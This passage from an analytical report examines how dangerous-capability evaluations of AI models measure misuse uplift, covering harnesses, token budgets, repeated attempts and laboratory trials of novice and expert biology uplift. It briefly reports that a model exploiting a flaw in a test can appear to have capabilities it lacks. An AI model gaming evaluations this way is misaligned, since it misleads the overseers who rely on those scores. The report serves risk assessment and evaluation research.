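ARC Prize now reports both results because a shared harness shows how models compare with the same minimal support, while a developer's own harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The result from the developer's harness is usually more relevant for estimating misuse, because people use models through products. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, already use both settings.

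Harness effects are smaller in the biological test that Wang, Xu and colleagues describe in *BioSecBench-Function*, a manuscript from the company LatchBio. In each of its 111 tasks, a model must interpret experimental data about viruses, bacteria or toxins, for instance to judge whether a variant escapes an antibody. Wang and colleagues ran 22 combinations of model and harness, three times on each task. Pass rates ranged from 25.4 to 50.3 per cent, mostly because of differences between models. Changing the harness shifted any single model's pass rate by at most about 8 points. No harness was best for every model. Opus 5 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in a harness called PI, while the older Opus 4.8 did better in PI.

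Those pass rates leave out refusals, on the reasoning that a model can show a capability only on tasks it attempts, which is close to Harding and Sharadin's view. As a result, each combination is scored on a different set of tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and solves five, for a pass rate of 50 per cent. If a filter blocks the five it would have failed, its pass rate rises to 100 per cent, although it solves the same five tasks. Opus 4.8 similarly scored 100 per cent in PI and 58 per cent in Claude Code on questions about transmissibility, because in PI it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code.

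Counting refusals as failures changes the order of the top models. Opus 5 in Claude Code drops from 50.3 to 42.3 per cent, behind xAI's Grok 4.6 at 44.1. Scores that count refusals this way describe the models with their safeguards on. Neither these scores nor the original ones show how Opus 5 would have done on the tasks it refused.

### Token budgets

The clearest evidence about token budgets comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which measured success against the number of tokens used on seven benchmarks. Two were simulated cyberattacks. One consisted of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a test system to find a hidden string of characters, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, The Last Ones, is a single long attack on a simulated network,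 with 32 milestones and up to 100 million tokens.

Scores on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models tested. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed unable to get further, and Mythos Preview, the newest, had already reached most of the milestones.

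"Still improving" has a precise meaning here. If y(B) is the score at budget B, the slope at the cap is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

which is the number of points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the curve kept its present slope. McFadyen and colleagues called growth weak when g was below 1. That is a low bar. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, a curve passes if the last doubling of the budget added more than 0.3 points. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, a model makes 355 attempts, so two late successes are enough. The label alone does not show that the growth was large.

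A model can score higher when it has a larger token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, reports that about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 4 points, for example, going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens adds about 17, and adding another 17 requires a budget of a billion tokens. This pattern can't continue for ever, because a success rate can't pass 100 per cent, but it can hold for a long time before the gain per doubling visibly shrinks.

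Ordinary people can afford these budgets. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60.

Models also seem able to handle longer tasks when they have a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

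Extra tokens raised scores less on other benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. On a software engineering benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million also added 0.3 points. The gain also depends on the starting budget, since AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on software engineering tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

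*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity, where more spending raised success on an attack benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and least where feedback is weak or absent. In contrast to AISI's cyber results, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined. Both findings can be right, because performance can level off on some tasks and keep rising on others. But it would be a mistake to apply AISI's cyber results to biology, where checking a result may take days of laboratory work.

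### Repeated attempts

A misuser can also spend a budget on several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts (p = 0.05) and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64 per cent in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 99.4 per cent in 100. The same model can therefore look nearly useless or nearly certain to succeed, depending on how many attempts the test allows.

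The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others. But success rates often differ widely between tasks, even when the average is 5 per cent. The table shows three invented models that all succeed on 5 per cent of first attempts.

| Attempts (k) | 5% chance on every task | 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | Certain success on 1 task in 20, 0% on the rest |
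|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% | 5% |

When tasks differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts. An evaluator who wants to know the effect of 20 attempts has to estimate p for each task or run the 20 attempts.

The other assumption is that someone can recognise a success. Anyone can tell whether an attempt to open a lock has worked. But a person who has a hundred written answers to a hard question, can't tell which are right and picks one at random still has only a 5 per cent chance of being right.

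Partial checking has a limited benefit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a check passes all of them along with 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 145 answers pass, 50 correct and 95 wrong, so a user who takes an answer that passed is right 34 per cent of the time. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they can't raise that 34 per cent.

McFadyen and colleagues directly measured the value of checking by letting models submit answers repeatedly, with or without being told whether each one was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the smaller gain depends on some outside help to identify the correct answer, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success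 rates fell on most benchmarks, because models sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Further training

In the broadest sense, elicitation includes training a model further, which can be cheap compared with building it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), better prompting and access to tools. It compared each improvement with the increase in the original training's computing power that would have raised the score as much. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

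MIRI's analysis estimates how much extra compute at run time can make up for less training. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much compute when it runs to perform as well. At that rate, if a technique helps as much as five times the training compute, about ten times as many tokens could replace it. The rate varies by task, and MIRI also finds that models with more training score higher at any budget, so extra tokens don't fully replace training. But these ways of raising a score can partly substitute for one another, so an evaluator can't add up the gains measured separately for each.

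Further training also makes it unclear whether an evaluator is still testing the same model, because it changes the parameters, which Harding and Sharadin count as part of the model. A short run that teaches a model to answer in a given format seems to bring out an ability it already had, while a long run on new scientific material seems to add a new one. No sharp line separates the two, so an evaluator has to state how much training is allowed before the result counts as a different model.

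### Is there a ceiling?

Google DeepMind argued in April 2025 that some improvement in a model's score is always possible, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. On this view, a tester can't establish a model's capability by raising its score until nothing improves it any more.

A ceiling does exist in a narrow mathematical sense. Let M(B) be the highest success rate that anyone could obtain from the model at a total cost of at most B. Raising B can't lower M(B), because every cheaper method is still available, and M(B) can't exceed 100 per cent. M(B) must therefore approach a limit as B grows.

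The objection is that this limit describes the effort rather than the model. With unlimited effort, a tester could write the solution into the prompt, build a harness that solves the task with ordinary software, or train the model on the answers. Any of these would bring both weak and strong models to 100 per cent. Harding and Sharadin's program that prints random text would also reach 100 per cent, given only unlimited attempts.

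As an example of uplift, suppose a group with the model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts and a group without it succeeds on 1 per cent, and both are allowed the same number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Success with model | Success without | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 46 |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 36 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 1 |

As effort increases, uplift first grows and then almost disappears, because people without the model also succeed if they can try for long enough. An evaluator who raises the budget as far as possible could therefore go past the point where the model makes the most difference.

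The objection holds for unlimited effort, but not for M(B) at a stated budget. Under the same limit of 100 million tokens, Sonnet 4.5 stalled early in The Last Ones, while Mythos Preview got through most of it, so the difference must come largely from the models. Evaluators can also test whether a score is due to the harness by running a much weaker model in it and seeing whether that model scores nearly as well.

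Even with a stated budget, an evaluator must choose whose costs to count. A skilled team may need months to discover a good harness, but once the team publishes it, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. A misuser with $1,000 can therefore do more with the same model each year. The evaluator can include only methods that are already public, or also allow for methods that people will probably find while the model is in use. The second estimate is more relevant to a release decision, but it is partly a forecast.

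A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit either. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still bring new tasks within a model's reach. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop a test, but a curve that flattens does so only for the harness being tested, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can produce the same shape. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3 per cent came from the official harness at maximum reasoning effort, and an evaluator who tried only that harness could have mistaken it for the model's limit. Google DeepMind's point therefore holds in practice, since evaluators can decide how much elicitation to require but can't tell from the results whether they have found the best method.

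### When a score is a lower bound

Because better elicitation may exist, evaluators usually read an elicited score as a lower bound. The logic is that the methods a tester tried are a subset of the methods available at that budget. The best result in the subset can't be higher than the best result overall, so

best result among methods tried ≤ M(B)

AISI applies this reading to any test that stops while the curve is still rising. So a score above a threshold shows that the model can cross it, but a score below the threshold shows only that these testers did not get the model to cross it with these methods.

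The inequality holds for true success rates, but a test yields estimates, and chance can push an estimate above the true value. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses gets 25 per cent without knowing anything. Picking the best of many methods also inflates the estimate. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30 per cent. The standard error of each result is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 results will on average be nearly 1.9 standard errors too high, so the best-scoring prompt will appear to succeed about 42 per cent of the time. The tester can correct for this by running that prompt again on new tasks and reporting the new result with its margin of error.

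When a rigid scorer rejects correct answers, as in Hua and colleagues' example, the score is too low but remains a valid lower bound, though a poor one. When a scorer accepts wrong answers, the score is no longer a reliable lower bound, and repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a model can't do a task at all but the scorer wrongly accepts 2 per cent of its answers, then 20 independent attempts will produce at least one apparent success 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 per cent of the time. Cheating can also inflate a score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have a capability it lacks.

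Even a sound lower bound on a model's score is not a lower bound on uplift. Testers measure the score in their own harness, and users may get less out of the model. Uplift is also the success rate with the model, p1, minus the rate without it, p0, and testers may put different amounts of effort into the two. Suppose they spend months improving how the model is used and find that at least 30 per cent of people succeed with it, while 10 per cent succeed with an ordinary search engine. The uplift appears to be at least 20 points. But if equally good preparation would have raised the rate without the model to 25 per cent, the uplift could be as low as 5 points. A lower bound on uplift requires a lower bound on p1 and an upper bound on p0, and more elicitation of the model provides only the first.

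## What did the largest laboratory trial of novice uplift measure?

A randomized trial of the task itself estimates p1 and p0 together, from people who use the model as well as they can. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that slightly fewer novices completed the main set of tasks with AI than without it. Data from the same participants also gave positive estimates of uplift for most single tasks, nearly all intermediate steps and tasks of this kind in general. The estimates differ because they describe different quantities, and the researchers had planned only some of them in advance.

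### The design

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of general training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet (the model group) and 76 to use the internet alone (the internet group). Over eight weeks, both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

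The participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The other two were measuring RNA and a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid. The researchers gave them the goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts.

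The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. The model group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that catch dangerous requests.

The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome before the trial began, and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. They later changed some scoring rules. After the trial ended, but while still blind to the groups, they lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material for the original threshold to be fair. Because they were blind, they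 couldn't have made this change to favour one group. But an uplift figure depends on how success is scored, so the trial measured success at a slightly different task from the one first registered.

### Several uplifts from one set of participants

The table shows the results for everyone assigned to a group, with people who dropped out counted as failures.

| Outcome | Model group | Internet group | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Status |
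|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Planned, primary |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Planned, secondary |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Planned, secondary |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | Planned, secondary |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | Planned, secondary |
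| Core tasks, pooled analysis | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | Post hoc |
| A "typical" task, pooled analysis | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, since Active Site reasoned that a person who fails at any of them can't construct a virus from start to finish. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group succeeded at all three, and the model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The interval for this ratio is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

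The strongest evidence that the models helped comes from cell culture, where the difference was 13.6 percentage points. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 6 per cent of the time (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance rule, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). The result for everyone estimates the effect of offering access, including to people who soon give up. The result for regular attenders is probably closer to the effect on a determined misuser, but access to the models may have influenced who stayed, which weakens the protection of random assignment. The rule left 64 people in each group, so any distortion is probably small.

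Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing four secondary outcomes because, they argued, each task involves a distinct skill. If the models had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05 in 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19 per cent of such trials. The cell culture result is therefore promising, but the evidence is weaker than the paper implies when it says that access "did improve" performance.

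The model group was ahead on two of the three core tasks but behind on completing all three. The rates and group sizes imply that 14 people in the model group succeeded at virus production, compared with 9 in the internet group. But only 4 of the 14 also succeeded at the other two core tasks, compared with 5 of the 9. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the overall rates gives 2.0 per cent for the model group and 1.2 per cent for the internet group. Both figures are well below the actual rates, and their order is reversed. The product is exact only if each rate is calculated among the people who succeeded at the earlier tasks. In both groups, the same few people tended to succeed at several tasks, so the primary outcome depends on who succeeded at each task as well as on how many did.

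After seeing how few people had completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression to all five together. It treats the tasks as members of a wider family and pulls each estimate towards the family's average, most strongly where a task has little data. It also assigns each participant a skill level, since someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at another. For the core tasks, the regression gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the estimate is also influenced by results from the tasks on which the model group did better.

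The figure of 1.42 is a prediction for another task of the same family, which nobody attempted. If the regression's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the ratio for such a task lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that it is above 1. (The planned comparison has the same upper limit by coincidence.) This prediction resembles a universe score, which is an average over the tasks that the researchers would have accepted. The researchers chose five tasks to represent the family, and participants could start some of them only after completing others. Whether the average applies to a sixth task is a matter of judgement.

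Active Site's plain-language summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the average novice's uplift. A reader could easily mistake this range for the uncertainty in the headline result, but it matches the pooled estimate for the core tasks. The range for the planned comparison starts much lower, at 0.24.

Another exploratory analysis divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. At every step except the last one of cloning, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group had got that far. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps, so the count depends on how one divides the work. Because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, an early lead carries over into later steps until enough people drop out to cancel it. The 21 steps are therefore much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be. To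 avoid counting the same progress repeatedly, Hong and colleagues also ran a regression on the furthest step each person reached. Depending on the task, it gives a probability of 81 to 96 per cent that the models helped people get further.

The amount of partial progress measured depends on the threshold the researchers chose. For virus production, the planned intermediate goal was a fluorescent marker in more than 25 per cent of the cells, and ten people in each group reached it. The analysis by steps used a threshold of 5 per cent, and the model group was ahead on that measure.

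Uplift can also mean saving time. The model group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole period. This analysis was planned but exploratory. Speed matters more to a misuser with a deadline than to one who can keep trying for a year.

### Low power

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large if it was real (90 per cent power), they needed about 75 people in each group, and they recruited almost exactly that many.

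But only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded. From there, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise to 12.3 per cent, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect it. It would have had 73 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which means a rise to 17.4 per cent. Under the usual formula, a trial needs about 440 people per group to detect a rise from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent, compared with 75 under the original assumption.

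The researchers also misjudged where the models would help. They assumed that access would raise success at cloning by 27 percentage points, from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent, and success at cell culture by only 5, from 53 to 58. But cell culture had the larger gain, and fewer than one in five participants in either group succeeded at cloning. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12 per cent to succeed at the core tasks without models and 27 per cent with them, which was also too high.

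Despite its low power, the trial did exclude some possibilities. The 95 per cent interval for the difference on the primary outcome runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, well below both the 21.6 points the planners assumed and the 15 the forecasters expected. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both the planners' assumption (40.4/18.8 = 2.15) and the forecast (27/12 = 2.25). The trial therefore gives good evidence against the expected number of extra successes per hundred novices, but not against the expected multiple. When fewer than 7 people in 100 succeed unaided, even doubling the rate adds fewer than 7 successes. This is reassuring about novices with eight weeks and this level of skill, but less so about people who would start from a higher success rate, if the models multiplied their rate in the same proportion.

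### What counted as access to a model

Participants in the model group could choose among the three companies' models, switch between them and use several at once. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7 per cent of the tokens they used, Google's Gemini 2.5 for 32.6 per cent and Claude for 25.7 per cent. The selection also changed during the trial. GPT-5 was added on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end.

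The amount of use varied even more, from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. In the model group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to spot a problem. Two people left within 48 hours without using a model, and the main analysis still counts them in the model group. Even the heaviest user consumed less than 3 per cent of the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed a model in a single attempt at a cyber task. People asking questions in a chat window use tokens differently from software running a model on its own, but the contrast shows how far ordinary use can be from a test designed to get the most out of a model.

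The comparison between the groups is valid for this mixture of models, used by these people, as it was for the mixture of two chatbot versions in the weather-station example. It doesn't give the uplift of o3, Claude Opus 4 or any other single model. Comparing the users of one model with the users of another wouldn't give it either, because participants chose their own models.

The same caution applies to the amount of use. Hong and colleagues found no clear relation between tokens per session and success at cell culture, and took this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results. But the estimated odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a substantial benefit. The trial also did not randomize the amount of use. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which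 could hide a benefit from heavier use.

The participants' own opinions were less favourable to the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique is more useful to a beginner than reading a description of it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

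Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk" or the effect of models with added software and tools. Their participants were novices at using models as well as in biology, and more specialised AI systems for biology have appeared since. The results also don't show that a novice could carry out a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks that participants never had to combine.

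### Why people failed at cloning

The model group did worse on only one of the five tasks, cloning. Better models could raise p1 quickly if people failed because the models gave them bad advice, but might change little if people failed because they lacked practical skill.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tried to distinguish between these explanations by studying the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method of joining them. A language model should be most useful for this kind of step, which can be done entirely on a computer.

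Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong, and another four had used the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on step. The apparent success rate at that step therefore rises from 12/56 (21 per cent) to 12/29 (41 per cent).

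Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be 41 per cent, because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a workable plan. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Classifying people by their last attempt could also misclassify someone who started with the right pieces, made a practical mistake and then switched to the wrong ones.

To estimate roughly how much this uncertainty matters, suppose better advice had given all 31 a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded. There would have been about 13 more successes, and the model group's success rate at cloning would have been 32 per cent instead of 16. Uplift over the internet group's 18 per cent would have been about 14 percentage points instead of −3. If all 31 had failed at the practical work anyway, uplift would have stayed at −3. The notebooks record which plans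 people used, but we can't tell from them where between these values the uplift would have fallen.

The reanalysis mainly changes the explanation of the trial's result, since the success rates in both groups stay the same. The 41 per cent figure is the success rate for one step within the model group, not an uplift. The practical barrier also remains, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

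The two teams also agree more than their headlines suggest. Hong and colleagues had reported that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group first requested cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, also described answers that came quickly and looked plausible but were wrong. The teams differ in emphasis, with Hong and colleagues stressing how hard it was for novices to get accurate answers and acquire practical skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues putting more of the blame on the models.

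Rodriguez and colleagues' findings about later models support that emphasis. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and handle low-quality prompts much better. The second improvement matters especially for novices, who often don't know which details a model needs. A model that handles vague questions better can give them more uplift even if its best score with expert prompting stays the same. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

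That conclusion is plausible, but tests of a model's advice can't confirm it. An evaluator can give a 2026 model a question that a participant asked in 2025 and check whether the new answer is correct. But the participant's later questions depended on the old answers. Nobody can tell from the transcript what that person would have asked next, whether they would have recognised and followed the better advice, or whether their practical work would then have succeeded. Choosing pieces of DNA is also a favourable case, because a model can work out the answer from the sequences alone, whereas it can't handle the cells or the liquids. A better answer removes one known cause of failure, but estimating the new uplift would require people to attempt the tasks again, with and without the newer model.

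### The model and its users together

Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, argues in an essay for METR that trials of this kind measure the combined effect of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. People may be slow to learn how to get good help from a model, and other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. A trial that ends before either happens may underestimate what the model can contribute in the real world. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices with access to o3 and similar models did no better on the primary outcome.

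Whether this counts as an underestimate depends on which uplift is being estimated. For novices given mid-2025 models and four hours of training, clumsy prompts and unused features are part of what the trial was meant to measure. The trial's participants are the wrong group for estimating the uplift to someone who has spent months learning to use the models, or who has a better harness. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience with biology or language models, or skill at nonverbal reasoning, changed the models' effect on cell culture, but a trial of this size could easily miss such differences.

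Righetti doesn't claim to know the direction of the error, and says trials might also overestimate the real effect. One possible reason is that the trial supplied a laboratory and materials. This removed obstacles that could stop a real misuser whatever advice a model gave, in which case uplift outside the laboratory would be smaller. But if a model could help someone overcome those obstacles, the trial left out part of its uplift.

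Righetti nevertheless considers the trial very informative, partly because it provides a baseline for novices without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That baseline is uncertain. Five of 76 people succeeded, so the 95 per cent interval for p0 runs from roughly 3 to 14 per cent. Righetti also thinks the results suggest that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but he advises policymakers to weigh them alongside other evidence.

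## How do the user and the comparison group change the result?

On written biology questions, novices have gained far more from language models than Active Site's participants did in the laboratory, with models from about the same period. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets and compared their accuracy with and without models. ("In silico" means that all the work happens on a computer.)

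Ten of the novices, most of them from subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered questions from six of the sets. They switched between working with and without models from one question to the next, so the researchers could compare each person's work in both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them a condition and a long computing task, with a time limit of up to 13 hours. People in the model condition could consult OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, several Claude models and others. People in the comparison condition could search the web, but with Google's AI summaries switched off.

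Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be one too. Their adjusted accuracies are about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise 5 per cent to about 18 per cent, whereas multiplying 5 per cent by 4.16 gives about 21 per cent. The risk ratio, which compares the accuracies directly, is therefore closer to 3.5.

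### Novices who scored below their own models

On most of the test sets, the best model alone scored higher than the novices did with help from several models. On questions about molecular biology techniques, for example, novices with models got 25.3 per cent right, while the best model alone got 49.2 per cent. A novice who had pasted every question into that model and copied its answers would have nearly doubled their score.

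Part of this gap comes from hindsight, because the researchers can use the answer key to see which model did best, while a novice has to guess. On questions about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3 per cent and the average model scored 41.1 per cent, so the novices did about as well as if they had copied answers from a model picked at random. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

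The novices may also have rejected good advice. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but the study did not randomize deference, and people may defer more on questions that are easy for models. The novices also could not reliably tell when they were right. When they were completely sure of an answer, they averaged about 45 per cent accuracy with models and 35 per cent without.

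The clearest exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence is weak, because the study used only 18 questions from this set, and 27.8 per cent equals five right answers out of 18. The researchers also stopped collecting data for this set early, after a few participants found questions posted online.

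In the function U, how a user works with a model is part of the elicitation, and for written questions it can be the weakest part. Telling the novices which model to trust, and to copy its answer, might have raised p1 sharply on some of the sets. Such advice is easy to pass on. The measured uplift is therefore correct for people who work out for themselves how to use the models, but probably too low for the same people after a short briefing. This doesn't apply to laboratory work, where copying an answer doesn't complete the task.

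Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four test sets that had expert results. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half, so some of the novices' advantage may come from the extra time.

### Trials with experts

Anthropic has tested whether its models help people with doctorates in biology, and it publishes the results in its system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) had experts write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring scheme. Graders marked each protocol and also counted up to 18 critical failures, errors that would each probably make the protocol useless.

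The table compares this trial with two earlier ones. For each trial, Anthropic reports the score of the group that used the model and the ratio of that score to the internet-only group's score. Dividing the score by the ratio gives the internet-only group's approximate score.

| Model | Score with model | Reported ratio | Implied score without | Difference | Critical failures with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
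| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

Anthropic had announced in advance that it would treat it as an important signal if the model more than doubled participants' scores or brought their average number of critical failures below 4.5. Opus 4.5 fell just short of doubling the score. Only 10 people used the model and 11 had the internet alone, so the ratio would have reached 2 if one of the model users had scored about a tenth of the scale higher.

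The ratio also depends on which internet-only group's score is the denominator. Both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days for the task, while both groups in the Opus 4 trial had two. Anthropic attributes the later internet-only group's higher score to the extra time. Dividing 0.668 by the earlier internet-only group's 0.27 would have given a ratio of about 2.4, well over the mark. Anthropic was right to use the group with the same four days, but the example shows that "internet only" is not a fixed standard even across one developer's trials.

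In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) gives the people who used Opus 4.5 an average score of 0.61 instead of 0.668. If the internet-only score stayed at 0.34, the ratio would fall from 1.97 to 1.8. Anthropic also lowered the limit on critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, saying that the stricter limit better reflects how hard it is to turn a complex protocol into laboratory work. The stricter limit did not change the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures, but it did change the verdict on the next model.

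That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic (2026) tested on the same kind of task. Six biologists had the internet alone, ten also had Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Everyone had 16 hours to work. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group and averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old limit but not the new one. The best protocol in each of the two model groups contained two critical failures, so the Mythos Preview group improved on the Opus 4.6 group's average but not on its best result. For a threat that needs only one capable person, the best result may matter more than the average, but groups of ten and twelve are too small to show much about how good a rare best result could be.

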